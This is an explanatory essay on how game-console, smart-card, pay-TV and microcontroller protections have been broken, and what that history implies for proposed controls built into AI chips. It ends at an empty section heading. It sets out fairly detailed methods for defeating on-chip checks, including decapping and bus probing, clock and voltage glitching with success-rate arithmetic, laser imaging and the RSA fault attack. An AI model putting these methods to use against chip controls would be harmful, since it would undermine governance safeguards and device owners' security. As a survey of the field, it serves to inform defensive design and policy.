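# What the breaking of game consoles, disc protections and smart cards says about controls built into AI chips

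## What is an on-chip control, and who tries to defeat it?

An on-chip control is a mechanism in a chip, or in its firmware (the built-in software that runs on it), that limits what the chip's owner can do with it or reports what the owner does. The controls in game consoles block unapproved games, those in pay-TV cards unlock only the channels a subscriber has paid for, and those in many printers reject other makers' cartridges. Companies have sold devices with such controls for more than thirty years, and hobbyists, pirates, competitors and academics have tried to break the controls throughout that time.

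Policy researchers now propose similar controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), for the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes operating licences that a chip needs to keep working, and ways for a chip's user to prove to an outsider what they have computed. CNAS notes that commercial versions of this technology do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Consoles, cards and cartridges have faced attackers with physical access for decades.

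In all these cases the adversary is the customer. Unlike a bank's server, which protects its owner from strangers, a console protects its maker from the person who bought it. That person keeps the console at home, can work on it for as long as necessary, and can buy another if the first is ruined in the attempt.

*Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) analyses how control is divided in systems that use smart cards, the plastic cards with a small processor inside that serve as bank cards, phone SIMs and pay-TV cards. In an ordinary desktop computer, one party usually controls the processor, storage, programs and screen. A smart-card system divides that control among the cardholder, the owner of the data on the card, the issuer, the manufacturer, the software author and the owner of the terminal. Each division, or "split", makes a new attack possible. For example, a cardholder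 has a reason to steal the data on the card only if someone else owns it.

Consoles and pay-TV cards share the split between cardholder and data owner. Schneier and Shostack point out that, under this split, the card must protect its contents while controlling almost nothing around it. Even its electricity comes from a reader that the attacker may have built. They also point out that the holder can take the card to a laboratory, run any experiment they like, and destroy cards to learn how the design works.

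Schneier and Shostack preferred removing splits to hardening the card. A prepaid phone card that stores its own balance gives the holder a reason to edit it. If the card stores only an account number and the phone company keeps the balance in its database, the holder has no balance to edit, though they can still try to guess or steal other people's numbers. A console maker can make only limited use of this remedy, because the console has to accept or reject a disc on the spot in the owner's home, and the split between maker and owner is the whole purpose of the mechanism.

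Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, was probably too sweeping in doubting that anyone can build a hack-proof system that sits in the hackers' hands. He was writing after hackers reported that year that they had obtained keys to the PlayStation 5, and he said the lessons of the smart-card paper were general and still applied. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) reports that the best cryptographic modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, worked with students from 2000 to 2005 on one of them, the IBM 4758, and never found a way to attack its hardware. They did find commands that the attached computer could send to make the module leak PINs and keys. So physical protection can hold, at least in an expensive module built for banks, but an attacker may still be able to extract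 secrets through the module's commands.

### How a control is built

Most controls use three cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A symmetric key is a secret number that both scrambles and unscrambles data, so every party that reads the data, including the customer's device, must hold the key. A public-key signature uses a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot produce a new one. A device that only checks signatures therefore holds nothing that an attacker could use to forge them.

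The RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that the British company Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, shows how the parts fit together. According to Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features*, the chip's security features are optional, but nobody can turn them off once they are on. Suppose a company builds an electronic door lock around the chip and wants the lock to run only the company's own program.

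The company generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its offices. It burns a hash of the public key into the chip's one-time-programmable memory, a bank of microscopic fuses that can change state only once. It signs its program and stores the program, the signature and the public key in ordinary flash memory beside the RP2350. When the chip powers on, it runs its boot ROM, 32 kilobytes of code that is fixed in silicon at manufacture and cannot be patched. According to a summary by IOActive (2025), a security company that later attacked the chip, the boot ROM copies the program from flash into the chip's internal memory and checks the signature. The program runs only if the public key matches the hash in the fuses and the signature is valid.

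The lock's owner can rewrite the flash but cannot produce a valid signature for what they put there. Using their own key pair does not help, because the hash of the new public key will not match the one in the fuses. In larger devices, the first program checks a second, which checks a third, and the whole chain is called secure boot. Each stage relies on the one before it. The boot ROM and the fuses come first and rely on no earlier stage, so they are the root of trust, the part that designers assume to be sound and on which trust in every other part depends.

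A signature controls which code runs but doesn't hide that code. The program in the RP2350's flash is unencrypted, as IOActive points out, so the door lock's owner can copy and study it. A maker who also wants secrecy has to encrypt the memory, and the chip then needs its own secret key. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes an early example, the Dallas Semiconductor DS5002FP, a chip used in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment. Its processor encrypted both the data and the addresses it sent to an external memory, so someone tapping the wires saw only scrambled versions of both. Each chip had a different key, stored in a battery-backed register that an external alarm could erase.

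Some devices add attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. It signs with a private key stored on the chip, and anyone who trusts the matching public key can check the statement remotely. According to CNAS, Google already uses attestation to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But an owner who extracts the private key from the device can sign any statement they like.

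An attacker can thus try to read a secret, or to make the chip skip a check or get it wrong. The strength of the cryptography hardly matters for the second kind of attack.

### Four ways in

Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, sorted the known attacks into four families, which later authors describe under slightly different names:

- A software attack sends messages through the device's normal interface and exploits a flaw in its programs, protocols or cryptography.
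- A side-channel attack measures unintended information, such as power use or timing, that reveals what the chip is computing.
- Fault injection, or glitching, disturbs the chip's voltage, clock, reset line or surroundings so that it makes a useful error.
- An invasive attack opens the package and touches or alters the circuit.

The four families of attack differ sharply in how much effort they take to repeat. Invasive attacks take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory, Kömmerling and Kuhn write, and destroy the packaging. Once an attacker has prepared one of the other three for a particular processor and software version, it usually works on another card of that type within seconds. Attackers therefore often take a few cards apart to learn the design, then use that knowledge to develop a cheaper attack that leaves the card intact. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this pattern many times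 among pay-TV pirates.

Raspberry Pi's public test of the RP2350 gives some idea of how a modern chip fares. According to the company's *Security through transparency* (2025), it offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory within a month. When nobody did, the company doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of 2024, and received four valid entries. A firm it had hired found a fifth weakness. Three of the entries used fault injection, even though the chip has circuits built to detect glitches, and the fourth used invasive imaging. All four attacks needed physical access. One winner, Marius Muench, described several months of work with many dead ends. Muench, Cullen and colleagues note in *Security through Transparency* that such microcontrollers often supply the root of trust for larger systems, so a fault at this level can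 undermine everything that depends on it.

### The attacker and the guard

Anderson and Kuhn report a scale of attackers that IBM engineers proposed in 1991. Class I is clever outsiders, who may know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness rather than create one. Class II is knowledgeable insiders, who have specialised training, potential access to most of the system and often highly sophisticated instruments. Class III is funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and recruit class II insiders.

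Kuhn was a class I attacker by IBM's definitions, yet defeated a top commercial product, the DS5002FP. A European signals agency had described the Dallas series as the most secure processors on general sale. In less than three months of work in a student laboratory, Kuhn extracted all the secrets of some pay-TV systems that relied on the chip, using a personal computer, a home-made circuit costing under $100 and a test clip costing about $200. The attack fed the processor scrambled instructions and watched for recognisable effects, which gradually revealed how the encryption treated each byte. It did not require opening the chip or breaking its ciphers mathematically.

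By 2020 Anderson's chapter called the classification "a bit dated". Class I attackers now rent class III equipment, and class III includes commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. The classes still roughly measure money and skill, but they are no longer a good guide to who the attacker is.

Anderson and Kuhn put more weight on whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example is the Visa security module, a safe containing a microcomputer that banks used to generate and check PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks did not regard this as a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. In a later chapter, Anderson is less comfortable with this arrangement, because the guard who accompanies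 the engineer seldom understands what the engineer is doing. A pay-TV subscriber can attack a card with no guard present, and can collect as many cards as the attack requires.

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a class III opponent without supervision. Both were for checking compliance with arms treaties, and only one was used, a seismic sensor for verifying a nuclear test ban. Its builders fitted the instruments in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so that the seismometers would probably detect any tampering. Random inspections provided a further check. The package was meant only to detect interference. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that a designer who must be almost certain of not losing a key, as with the firing codes of nuclear weapons, should use explosives and also post guards. A senior official at an unnamed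 agency who read their draft agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that at most one can "impose cost and delay".

Designers can use three kinds of protection, which *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) compares to familiar objects. A tamper-resistant device makes the attack hard, like a bank vault. A tamper-responsive device reacts to the attack, like a burglar alarm, for instance by erasing its keys. A tamper-evident device keeps traces of the attack, like white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

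Each fails in a different way. If a vault has no alarm, the defender may not notice the loss, particularly if the attacker tidies up afterwards. An alarm can go off by mistake. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can reach −40°C, which makes a device that erases itself on freezing unsafe to ship by normal routes, and modules that Anderson's team bought on eBay arrived dead. Evidence of tampering is worthless, as Weingart stresses, unless somebody looks for it. This matters a great deal when the owner is the attacker, because the owner will not report the evidence.

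Kömmerling and Kuhn write that tamper evidence is the main concern in banking, where the bank can revoke a stolen key and the card gives its rightful holder no access they don't already have. They say copyright enforcement needs tamper resistance, because the security of the entire system can collapse once attackers have compromised a few cards.

### Breaking one device or all of them

Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, calls that kind of collapse a class break, meaning a break that, once found, works on every unit of a design with little extra effort. Picking a mechanical door lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. But someone may find a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks that lets them make a key card for every door, and can then publish software that lets people with no skill do the same.

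If finding a break costs *F*, and using it to defeat each device costs a further *c* in money and labour (the per-unit cost), then defeating *n* devices costs roughly *F* + *cn*, or an average of *F*/*n* + *c* each. With enough devices, *F*/*n* becomes negligible and the average falls to about *c*. Making the initial research ten times harder therefore delays the attacker but does not change that eventual cost.

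How the designer distributes keys greatly affects *c*. Anderson writes that pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a pirate who compromised it could make many counterfeit cards, whereas someone who breaks into a bank card can steal only from that one account. Public-key signatures also help, because they let designers reduce the secrets shared across a system to a handful of signing keys, which Anderson and Kuhn recommend protecting in depth.

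Devices with unique keys still share the same design. Every DS5002FP had its own key, but Kuhn's method did not depend on knowing it. The attacker had to connect the apparatus to each new target but did not have to repeat the three months of research. The RP2350 attacks are similar. The winners found weaknesses in the design, but exploiting them still requires a person to work on each chip at a bench.

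The defender's remaining resource is renewability, the ability to restore security after a break by changing keys, software or hardware in the field. A pay-TV company can post new cards to its subscribers fairly quickly and cheaply. Raspberry Pi could offer settings that blocked some of the attacks on the RP2350, but it could not mitigate two of them in chips already made. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a conference talk on the contest, describes the defences in a new revision of the chip, but these don't protect older chips already soldered into products.

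## What does it take to open a chip and read its secrets?

An invasive attack starts with decapping, removing the package to expose the bare silicon. This was the easy part of attacking a 1990s smart card. Acid dissolves the resin around the chip but leaves the silicon unharmed, so the chip normally still works afterwards. Anderson and Kuhn bought all the tools they needed for $30 in a pharmacy and wrote that the job required only school chemistry. Decapping has not become much harder since. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that laboratories still remove plastic packages, the most common kind, mainly with acid. Some newer packages hold several chips under one metal lid, which laboratories mill off.

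The attacker then has to map the chip, which is a stack of layers with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. Kömmerling and Kuhn photographed the surface through an optical microscope and joined the pictures into mosaics several metres across, then stripped off the metal and photographed what lay beneath. Memories stand out as regular grids, and buses, the bundles of parallel wires that carry data between memory and processor, are also easy to spot. An attacker rarely needs the whole circuit, only enough of it to find the wires worth tapping. However, Anderson and Kuhn report that a Cambridge team used image-processing software to reverse-engineer an entire processor, Intel's 80386, in two weeks.

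Some of the chip's contents are visible at this stage. Read-only memory (ROM) holds programs fixed at manufacture, and in one common type each bit is the presence or absence of a connection in the silicon. Once the attacker has removed the layers above, a microscope shows the bits as a pattern of marks. Another type stores bits as differences in the silicon's chemical make-up, which a stain reveals. Software can turn photographs of the memory into a program listing, though Kömmerling and Kuhn knew of an enthusiast who had reconstructed several kilobytes by hand. ROM does not usually contain keys, but it contains the routines that use them. A boot ROM is memory of this kind, so its designers cannot count on its contents staying secret.

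Keys on a smart card usually sit in EEPROM, a rewritable memory that stores bits as trapped electric charge. In 1999 it was not practical to read that charge cell by cell, so attackers recorded the data as it crossed the bus, the set of wires that carries everything the processor reads from memory. They used a probing station, a microscope with movable arms that each hold a tungsten needle sharpened to less than a tenth of a micrometre. They opened small windows in the chip's protective coating with a laser and rested the needles on the exposed wires. Attackers usually had more than 20 wires to record but used only two to four needles, so they repeated the same transaction many times and combined the recordings.

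Kömmerling and Kuhn estimated that a complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars, or over a hundred thousand for a high-end one, and that a new laser cutter cost about the same. They thought a patient attacker could assemble everything from second-hand equipment for under $10,000.

Listening to the bus captures only the data that the card uses, so pay-TV companies stored spare keys and algorithms on each card and left them unused until a signed message activated them. Attackers responded by making the processor read out everything. The processor's program counter holds the address of the next instruction and goes up one step at a time unless a jump instruction sends it elsewhere. If the attacker disables the jumps, the counter steps through the entire memory and every byte crosses the bus.

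A focused ion beam (FIB) machine can make this kind of alteration precisely. It fires gallium ions at the chip in a vacuum, cutting wires or, with the right gas present, depositing new metal and insulation. Anderson and Kuhn describe a typical attack that uses it to disconnect almost the whole processor from the bus, leaving only the memory and the program counter. The attacker can then read the entire memory with a single needle, one wire at a time. In 1996 they wrote that these machines cost several million dollars. Three years later Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that a modern one cost less than half a million, and that more than a hundred organisations had them. Pirates didn't need to buy one, because companies all over the world rented out time on them for a few hundred dollars an hour.

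### From one opened chip to thousands of intact ones

In Kömmerling and Kuhn's pattern, an expensive invasive attack leads to a cheap one that leaves the card intact, because the first can supply the knowledge the second needs. Probing requires very little prior knowledge, and much the same tools work on a wide range of products. A cheap attack from outside requires detailed knowledge of one processor and its software. For example, to disturb a card at the moment it checks a password, an attacker has to know which instruction makes the check and when it runs, and a listing of the ROM can supply both. After that, the attacker needs only equipment that can pass for an ordinary card reader, so the laboratory bill is part of the fixed cost *F* and the per-unit cost *c* is close to zero.

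Most of Kömmerling and Kuhn's design principles are inexpensive changes that would make one step or the other harder. Their simplest advice concerns the circuits that factories use to test each new chip, which give access to many internal wires at once. Card makers disabled these circuits by blowing a fuse, but attackers bridged the fuse and used the circuits to read out the whole memory. Kömmerling and Kuhn therefore wanted manufacturers to put the test circuits in the gap between neighbouring chips, where they would be destroyed when the chips are sawn apart. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026), on reading the memory of a badly damaged airbag module, notes that many chips still have factory test points that could give access to the memory. Finding out what each point does often takes full reverse engineering.

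Kömmerling and Kuhn also proposed a program counter that can advance only 127 bytes without a jump, so that an attacker could not make it step through the whole memory with a simple cut. They wanted the chip to skip clock ticks at random, so that an attacker could not predict when a given instruction would run. Of 1,000 ticks from the card reader, such a chip would act on about 250, and almost certainly between 200 and 300, so the card could still meet its deadlines. Finally, they wanted sensors tied into the start-up sequence, so that a chip with a dead sensor would not run. Otherwise an attacker could disable a sensor by cutting its wires.

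### How the defences fared

A sensor mesh is a layer of fine wires over the circuit, which the chip monitors for breaks and short circuits. Kömmerling and Kuhn rated it among the more effective obstacles to probing, but found surprising mistakes in products on sale. On one card, the bus ran several micrometres past the edge of the mesh, where a needle could reach it. Some of the mesh wires were connected at only one end, so an attacker could cut them without consequence. The most serious flaw was that a broken mesh only set a warning flag and relied on the card's software to erase the memory, which it couldn't do if the attacker had already stopped it from running.

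A well-designed mesh stops an attacker who has only needles, but one with an ion beam can drill between the wires, or cut a hole in the mesh and reconnect the severed wires around it. Even the ion beam may be unnecessary, since a post on IOActive's website (2007) reports that Flylogic, a small chip-analysis company, broke the mesh on an ST smart-card chip without one.

Alarms have a more basic problem on a smart card. The card has no power until somebody puts it in a reader, so an attacker can disable the alarm before switching the chip on. For this reason, Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection for cards against a carefully planned ion-beam attack, and they preferred larger modules with a battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests research into backup batteries and capacitors for enclosures around AI chips. Light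 sensors, which detect the removal of an opaque coating, did worse than meshes. Anderson and Kuhn found that card makers often left these sensors unused because false alarms made the cards unreliable, and that attackers could avoid the sensors fairly easily.

Hiding the design has not worked well either. Some card makers shuffled the order of the bus wires, which is easy to spot in a photograph. The US government's Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip, held a classified algorithm and a device key in tiny links made of a material that is hard to see under a microscope. Anderson and Kuhn say they were reliably told that at least one American chipmaker reverse-engineered it shortly after launch.

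Encryption is a better defence. Kuhn had beaten the DS5002FP's encrypted bus without opening the chip, but later designs also encrypted the memories inside the chip, so a needle on the memory wires picked up only scrambled data. However, a processor cannot execute a scrambled instruction, so the data has to be unencrypted somewhere near its core. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran Flylogic, showed that an attacker could reach it there.

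Tarnovsky attacked Infineon's SLE 66PE chip family, which combined most of the defences above. Infineon used these chips as Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which protect encryption keys in PCs, and as licensing chips in Xbox 360 products. According to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each, stripped them layer by layer and overlaid images of the layers in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. He then bridged the mesh circuits, which let him make holes three micrometres across without setting off the alarm, and placed needles on the unencrypted bus at the core. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reports that he also had to avoid traps in the chip's software. His slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010), end with a brief glitch that makes the processor output its memory, so he combined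 two of the four families of attack.

The project took six months according to GCN, and about nine according to *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010). Tarnovsky estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, and said that once he had worked out the technique, he needed six or seven hours per chip. Wilson reports that microscope time cost $350 an hour. If the attacker paid that rate for all of those hours, each further chip would cost roughly $2,100 to $2,450, not counting labour. A valuable secret could easily justify that cost, but a mass attack would be expensive, since a thousand chips would take 6,000 to 7,000 hours.

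Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, that the risk was manageable, and that "you are just attacking one computer". That is a fair answer for a PC whose TPM protects only that PC's secrets, but a poor one where many devices share a key or where someone could use the extracted code to make counterfeit chips, the danger that both GCN and Wilson raised.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip use a key without storing it while the power is off. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between chips of the same design, in properties such as signal delay, and a PUF measures these differences to derive the key each time it is needed. An attacker who photographs the unpowered memory will not find the key. But the chip must still produce the key to use it, and at that moment a PUF key is in principle as exposed to a probe as any other. A PUF would not by itself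 have stopped an attack like Tarnovsky's, which probed a running processor.

### What changed as transistors shrank

The cards that Kömmerling and Kuhn attacked had features of 500 to 1,000 nanometres (nm) and two layers of metal. In his slides, Tarnovsky told attackers to expect features below 220 nm and at least four layers. Chipmakers now sell generations of chips, called nodes, with names such as "7 nm", although these names no longer give the size of any particular part of the chip. Shrinking has made chips much more expensive to map. It has also made some kinds of reading physically harder, because light cannot resolve the smallest transistors.

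Visible light is too coarse for mapping modern circuits, so laboratories use scanning electron microscopes, removing one thin layer of the chip at a time. Karadağ and colleagues refer to "multi-million-dollar" equipment for preparing and imaging samples, whereas a good probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars in 1999. Perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and people still have to correct the software's mistakes. Most of the published work they reviewed covers nodes from 180 to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover the next generation of transistors, and none cover the newest. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) discusses a public set of images of chips from 90 to 28 nm. The people who compiled the set noted poorer image quality at the smaller sizes.

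This gap probably understates what a state can do. Karadağ and colleagues say that, because of their cost, these methods are used mainly in national security and supply-chain work, most of which is unpublished. They also note that the field has no broad hobbyist community. This is a change from the 1990s, when students and pay-TV pirates did much of the work.

X-rays may eventually close part of the gap. In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues mapped part of a commercial 7 nm chip in three dimensions, at a resolution of 4 nm, without slicing it layer by layer. Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, writes that the data took 40 hours to collect and that a stronger beam could in theory cut this to one. The method needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that few attackers can book. A laboratory instrument described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting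 detector* (2026) needs no accelerator, but it took just over ten hours to image a piece of a 130 nm chip with the volume of a cube about 11 micrometres on a side. With either method, a map of the wiring does not show the charges that represent a stored key.

Attackers now read live data through the back of the chip instead of the front. According to *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023), the many metal layers on a modern chip make analysis from the front impossible, but silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors from behind. Many packages also mount the chip face down, which leaves its back uppermost. In a technique called laser logic state imaging, the attacker makes the supply voltage ripple slightly while scanning the laser across the chip. Transistors that are on make the reflected light ripple too, and those that are off barely do, so the scan produces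 a picture of ones and zeros. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) explains that a single scan captures the whole state of a region. The technique doesn't require touching the chip with a needle, and a mesh on the front doesn't block it.

The data must not change during the scan, which normally means stopping the chip's clock. *Chypnosis* (2025) used a sharp drop in supply voltage to freeze the data, and applied the laser method to a 28 nm programmable chip. The attacker may not even need to know the chip's layout. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) cites an experiment in which researchers combined laser scans with machine learning to extract a key from a microcontroller's working memory without reverse-engineering its layout.

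The small size of transistors physically limits optical attacks. Even with the best lenses, infrared light focuses to a spot roughly 200 nm wide, which covers several transistors on the newest chips. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) accepts that lasers can extract keys at 28 nm, but argues that at 7 nm and below individual gates are very hard to see, and that designers can hide sensitive gates by packing them closely among others. The argument is strongest for irregular logic, because memory cells sit in a regular grid, which helps an attacker.

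Direct imaging of stored bits has become easier since 1999, when Kömmerling and Kuhn thought it impractical except for ROM. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* treats the technique as a way to recover data from chips too damaged to switch on.

The cost of altering a circuit depends on how many edits the attacker has to make. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip, so that an attacker with an ion beam would need thousands of precise edits to disable them on every unit. A design that leaves the decision to a separate security chip lacks this protection. The attacker can choose which of the two chips to open, and the security chip may be made on a much older node than the processor it guards.

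## How does a brief electrical fault make a chip skip a check?

A processor works in steps, and a glitch disrupts a step by giving it too little time. Kömmerling and Kuhn describe a smart-card processor as a few hundred flip-flops, small circuits that each hold one bit, connected by logic that computes each bit's next value. At each tick of a clock signal, every flip-flop samples its input and takes on that value. Anderson and Kuhn put the sampling window at a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

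New values have to reach the flip-flops before the next tick. Signals take longer on some routes through the transistors and wires than on others, so designers set the clock slow enough for the slowest route. Suppose the ticks are 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) apart, and one signal needs 4 nanoseconds while another needs 9. If an attacker sends a single tick early, after 7 nanoseconds, the first flip-flop samples the correct value, but the second may pick up an old or half-finished one. A dip in the supply voltage can cause the same error. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) explains that a clock glitch, such as this early tick, gives the signals less time, whereas a low voltage slows them down.

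A short disturbance therefore corrupts only the operations that were using a slow route at that moment, and the chip carries on from a slightly wrong state. Delays vary even between chips of the same type, so the attacker cannot predict how a particular glitch will change a particular instruction. But Anderson and Kuhn say a systematic search can be fairly simple. The attacker runs the card repeatedly with identical timing and varies the glitch until one has a useful effect.

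One example is a routine that sends a reply of a few bytes through a smart card's serial port. It keeps the address of the next byte and a count of the bytes left. On each pass, it stops if the count is zero. Otherwise it sends the byte, raises the address by one, lowers the count by one and goes back to the check.

Suppose a glitch disrupts the instruction that lowers the count of bytes left to send. The card sends a byte and moves to the next address, but the count stays the same, so the reply is one byte too long. An attacker who sees the extra byte knows the glitch works, and can repeat it on every pass to make the card send the rest of its memory, perhaps including keys.

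Corrupting the check itself can be even worse, because the routine stops only when the count is exactly zero. If a glitch corrupts a single instruction and the routine misses the zero, an eight-bit count wraps round from 0 to 255 and the card sends 256 extra bytes. With a 16-bit count, the loop would run through every address on a card with 16-bit addresses.

The same method works on a password or signature check, which usually ends in one instruction that jumps to either "accept" or "reject". If the attacker corrupts that jump, the chip may accept a wrong password or an unsigned program. The reset glitch that opened the Xbox 360 worked on this principle.

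### Precision and price

An attacker can time a clock or voltage glitch precisely but can't aim it precisely at one part of the chip, because the clock and the power supply reach the whole chip. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) rates both kinds of glitch as cheap. A clock glitch also requires control of the clock. A smart card takes its clock signal from the reader, but larger security modules can generate their own.

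An electromagnetic pulse affects a smaller area. The attacker places a coil over the chip and sends a high-voltage pulse through it, which induces currents in the circuit underneath. A laser is the most precise of the four because its light frees electric charge in the transistors it hits, but the attacker has to open the chip's package first, normally from the back.

The 2020 comparison rated lasers as expensive, but they no longer always are. The security company Fraktal published a design for a laser rig that anyone can build for under €500, whereas laboratory equipment had cost hundreds of thousands (*Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection Rig*). Breier and Hou concluded that attackers can fault most common processor types, often with a device costing less than $1,000 (*How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, 2022).

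### Why low odds are good enough

Even a well-aimed glitch usually fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, the blogger mkesenheimer reports a success rate of 2.5% on the RP2350 after narrowing down the settings. At that rate, an attacker needs 40 attempts on average, and 119 for a 95% chance of success. A cheap controller can reset the chip after every failure and try again unattended, making 119 attempts in about two minutes at one per second.

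If the attacker needs two independent faults in the same run, the probabilities multiply. Two faults at 2.5% each succeed together once in 1,600 runs, or about every 27 minutes at the same pace. Four faults would take 2.56 million runs, or about a month. Each extra fault makes the wait 40 times longer, but the attack can still be practical.

The multiplication applies only to the final attack. Beforehand, the attacker can often tune the faults one at a time, for instance by watching the chip's power use to see whether the first fault worked. The tuning times then add up instead of multiplying.

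A failed laser shot sometimes destroys the chip, however, according to *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements* from Tangem, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets. If each shot succeeds with probability *p* and destroys the chip with probability *d*, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + *d*). With *p* at 1% and *d* at 0.1%, that is about 91%. An attacker who destroys a chip can buy another and try again if every unit shares the secret, but not if the secret was unique to that chip.

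### One wrong signature

Some fault attacks need very little precision. RSA, a widely used signature scheme, has a public key that includes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *P* and *Q*. Anyone who finds either prime can work out the private key. Many chips save time by computing each signature in two halves, one using *P* and one using *Q*, and then combining the results. *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed that a single signature with an error in one half can reveal the private key.

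For example, a toy key might use *P* = 5 and *Q* = 11, so *N* = 55. To check a signature, the verifier cubes it, divides by 55 and sees whether the remainder equals the message. The correct signature on the message 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2. If a fault spoils the half of the calculation that uses 11 and the chip outputs 8 instead, the attacker cubes 8 to get 512 and subtracts the message to get 510. This number is divisible by 5, because the half that uses 5 was correct, but not by 11, because the other half was wrong. The greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is therefore 5, one of the secret primes.

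Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but a computer can find a greatest common divisor almost instantly. This form of the attack needs no correct signature for comparison and comes from a September 1996 memo by the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra. Other schemes leak their keys more slowly. Boneh and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need roughly 10,000 faulty runs of the Schnorr identification scheme to recover its key.

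Almost any error in either half of the signature calculation is enough, so the attacker does not have to hit a particular instruction. An attestation chip that signed its statements this way could leak the key that proves its identity. The chip can prevent this by checking each signature with the public key before releasing it, which takes a little time.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to repeat every important check. *SoK: A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) suggests adding a random delay before each repetition, so that the attacker cannot time the second fault from the first. Repetition makes the program longer and slower, and a chip that halts whenever the results differ will also halt after an accidental read error. Random delays make it harder to meet deadlines, and Kömmerling and Kuhn's randomised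 clock makes the processor about four times slower.

Detectors for abnormal voltage or clock speed are unreliable because normal fluctuations can set them off. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smart-card chips with an alarm for slow clocks. The clock fluctuated so much while a card was powering up that the alarm kept going off, so the card's operating system stopped using it. For similar reasons, many voltage detectors ignore very short disturbances, which are what a glitch attack uses.

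If a chip allowed only ten tries, a glitch that works 2.5% of the time would fail on all ten about 78% of the time. But the chip has to store its count of failures while the power is off, and the rewritable memory in 1990s cards wore out after 10,000 to a million writes. Kömmerling and Kuhn note that some pay-TV cards handled over a thousand exchanges an hour, so a counter updated at each one would have worn out in between ten hours and six weeks. Newer kinds of memory last far longer. The chip could also count only the faults it detects, but then glitches that the detectors miss wouldn't count toward the limit, and a bad power supply could permanently disable a customer's working device.

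Checks added in software have often delayed attackers only briefly. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, describes attacks on successive versions of a Microchip key-storage chip. Researchers reported breaking the first version with one laser fault in 2020 and its successor with two in 2021. Microchip revised the chip again, and Hériveaux found three more vulnerabilities. Every version used the same silicon with new code in its ROM, so the physical weakness in the rewritable memory remained. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3*, bypassed all the security features of a wireless chip that Espressif had redesigned after earlier fault attacks.

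Designers can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful fault. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, by Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the wallet maker Ledger, describes using a laser to get past a chip's signature check and run unauthorised code. Separate hardware still protected the stored secrets, which proved hard to extract.

### The RP2350 trial

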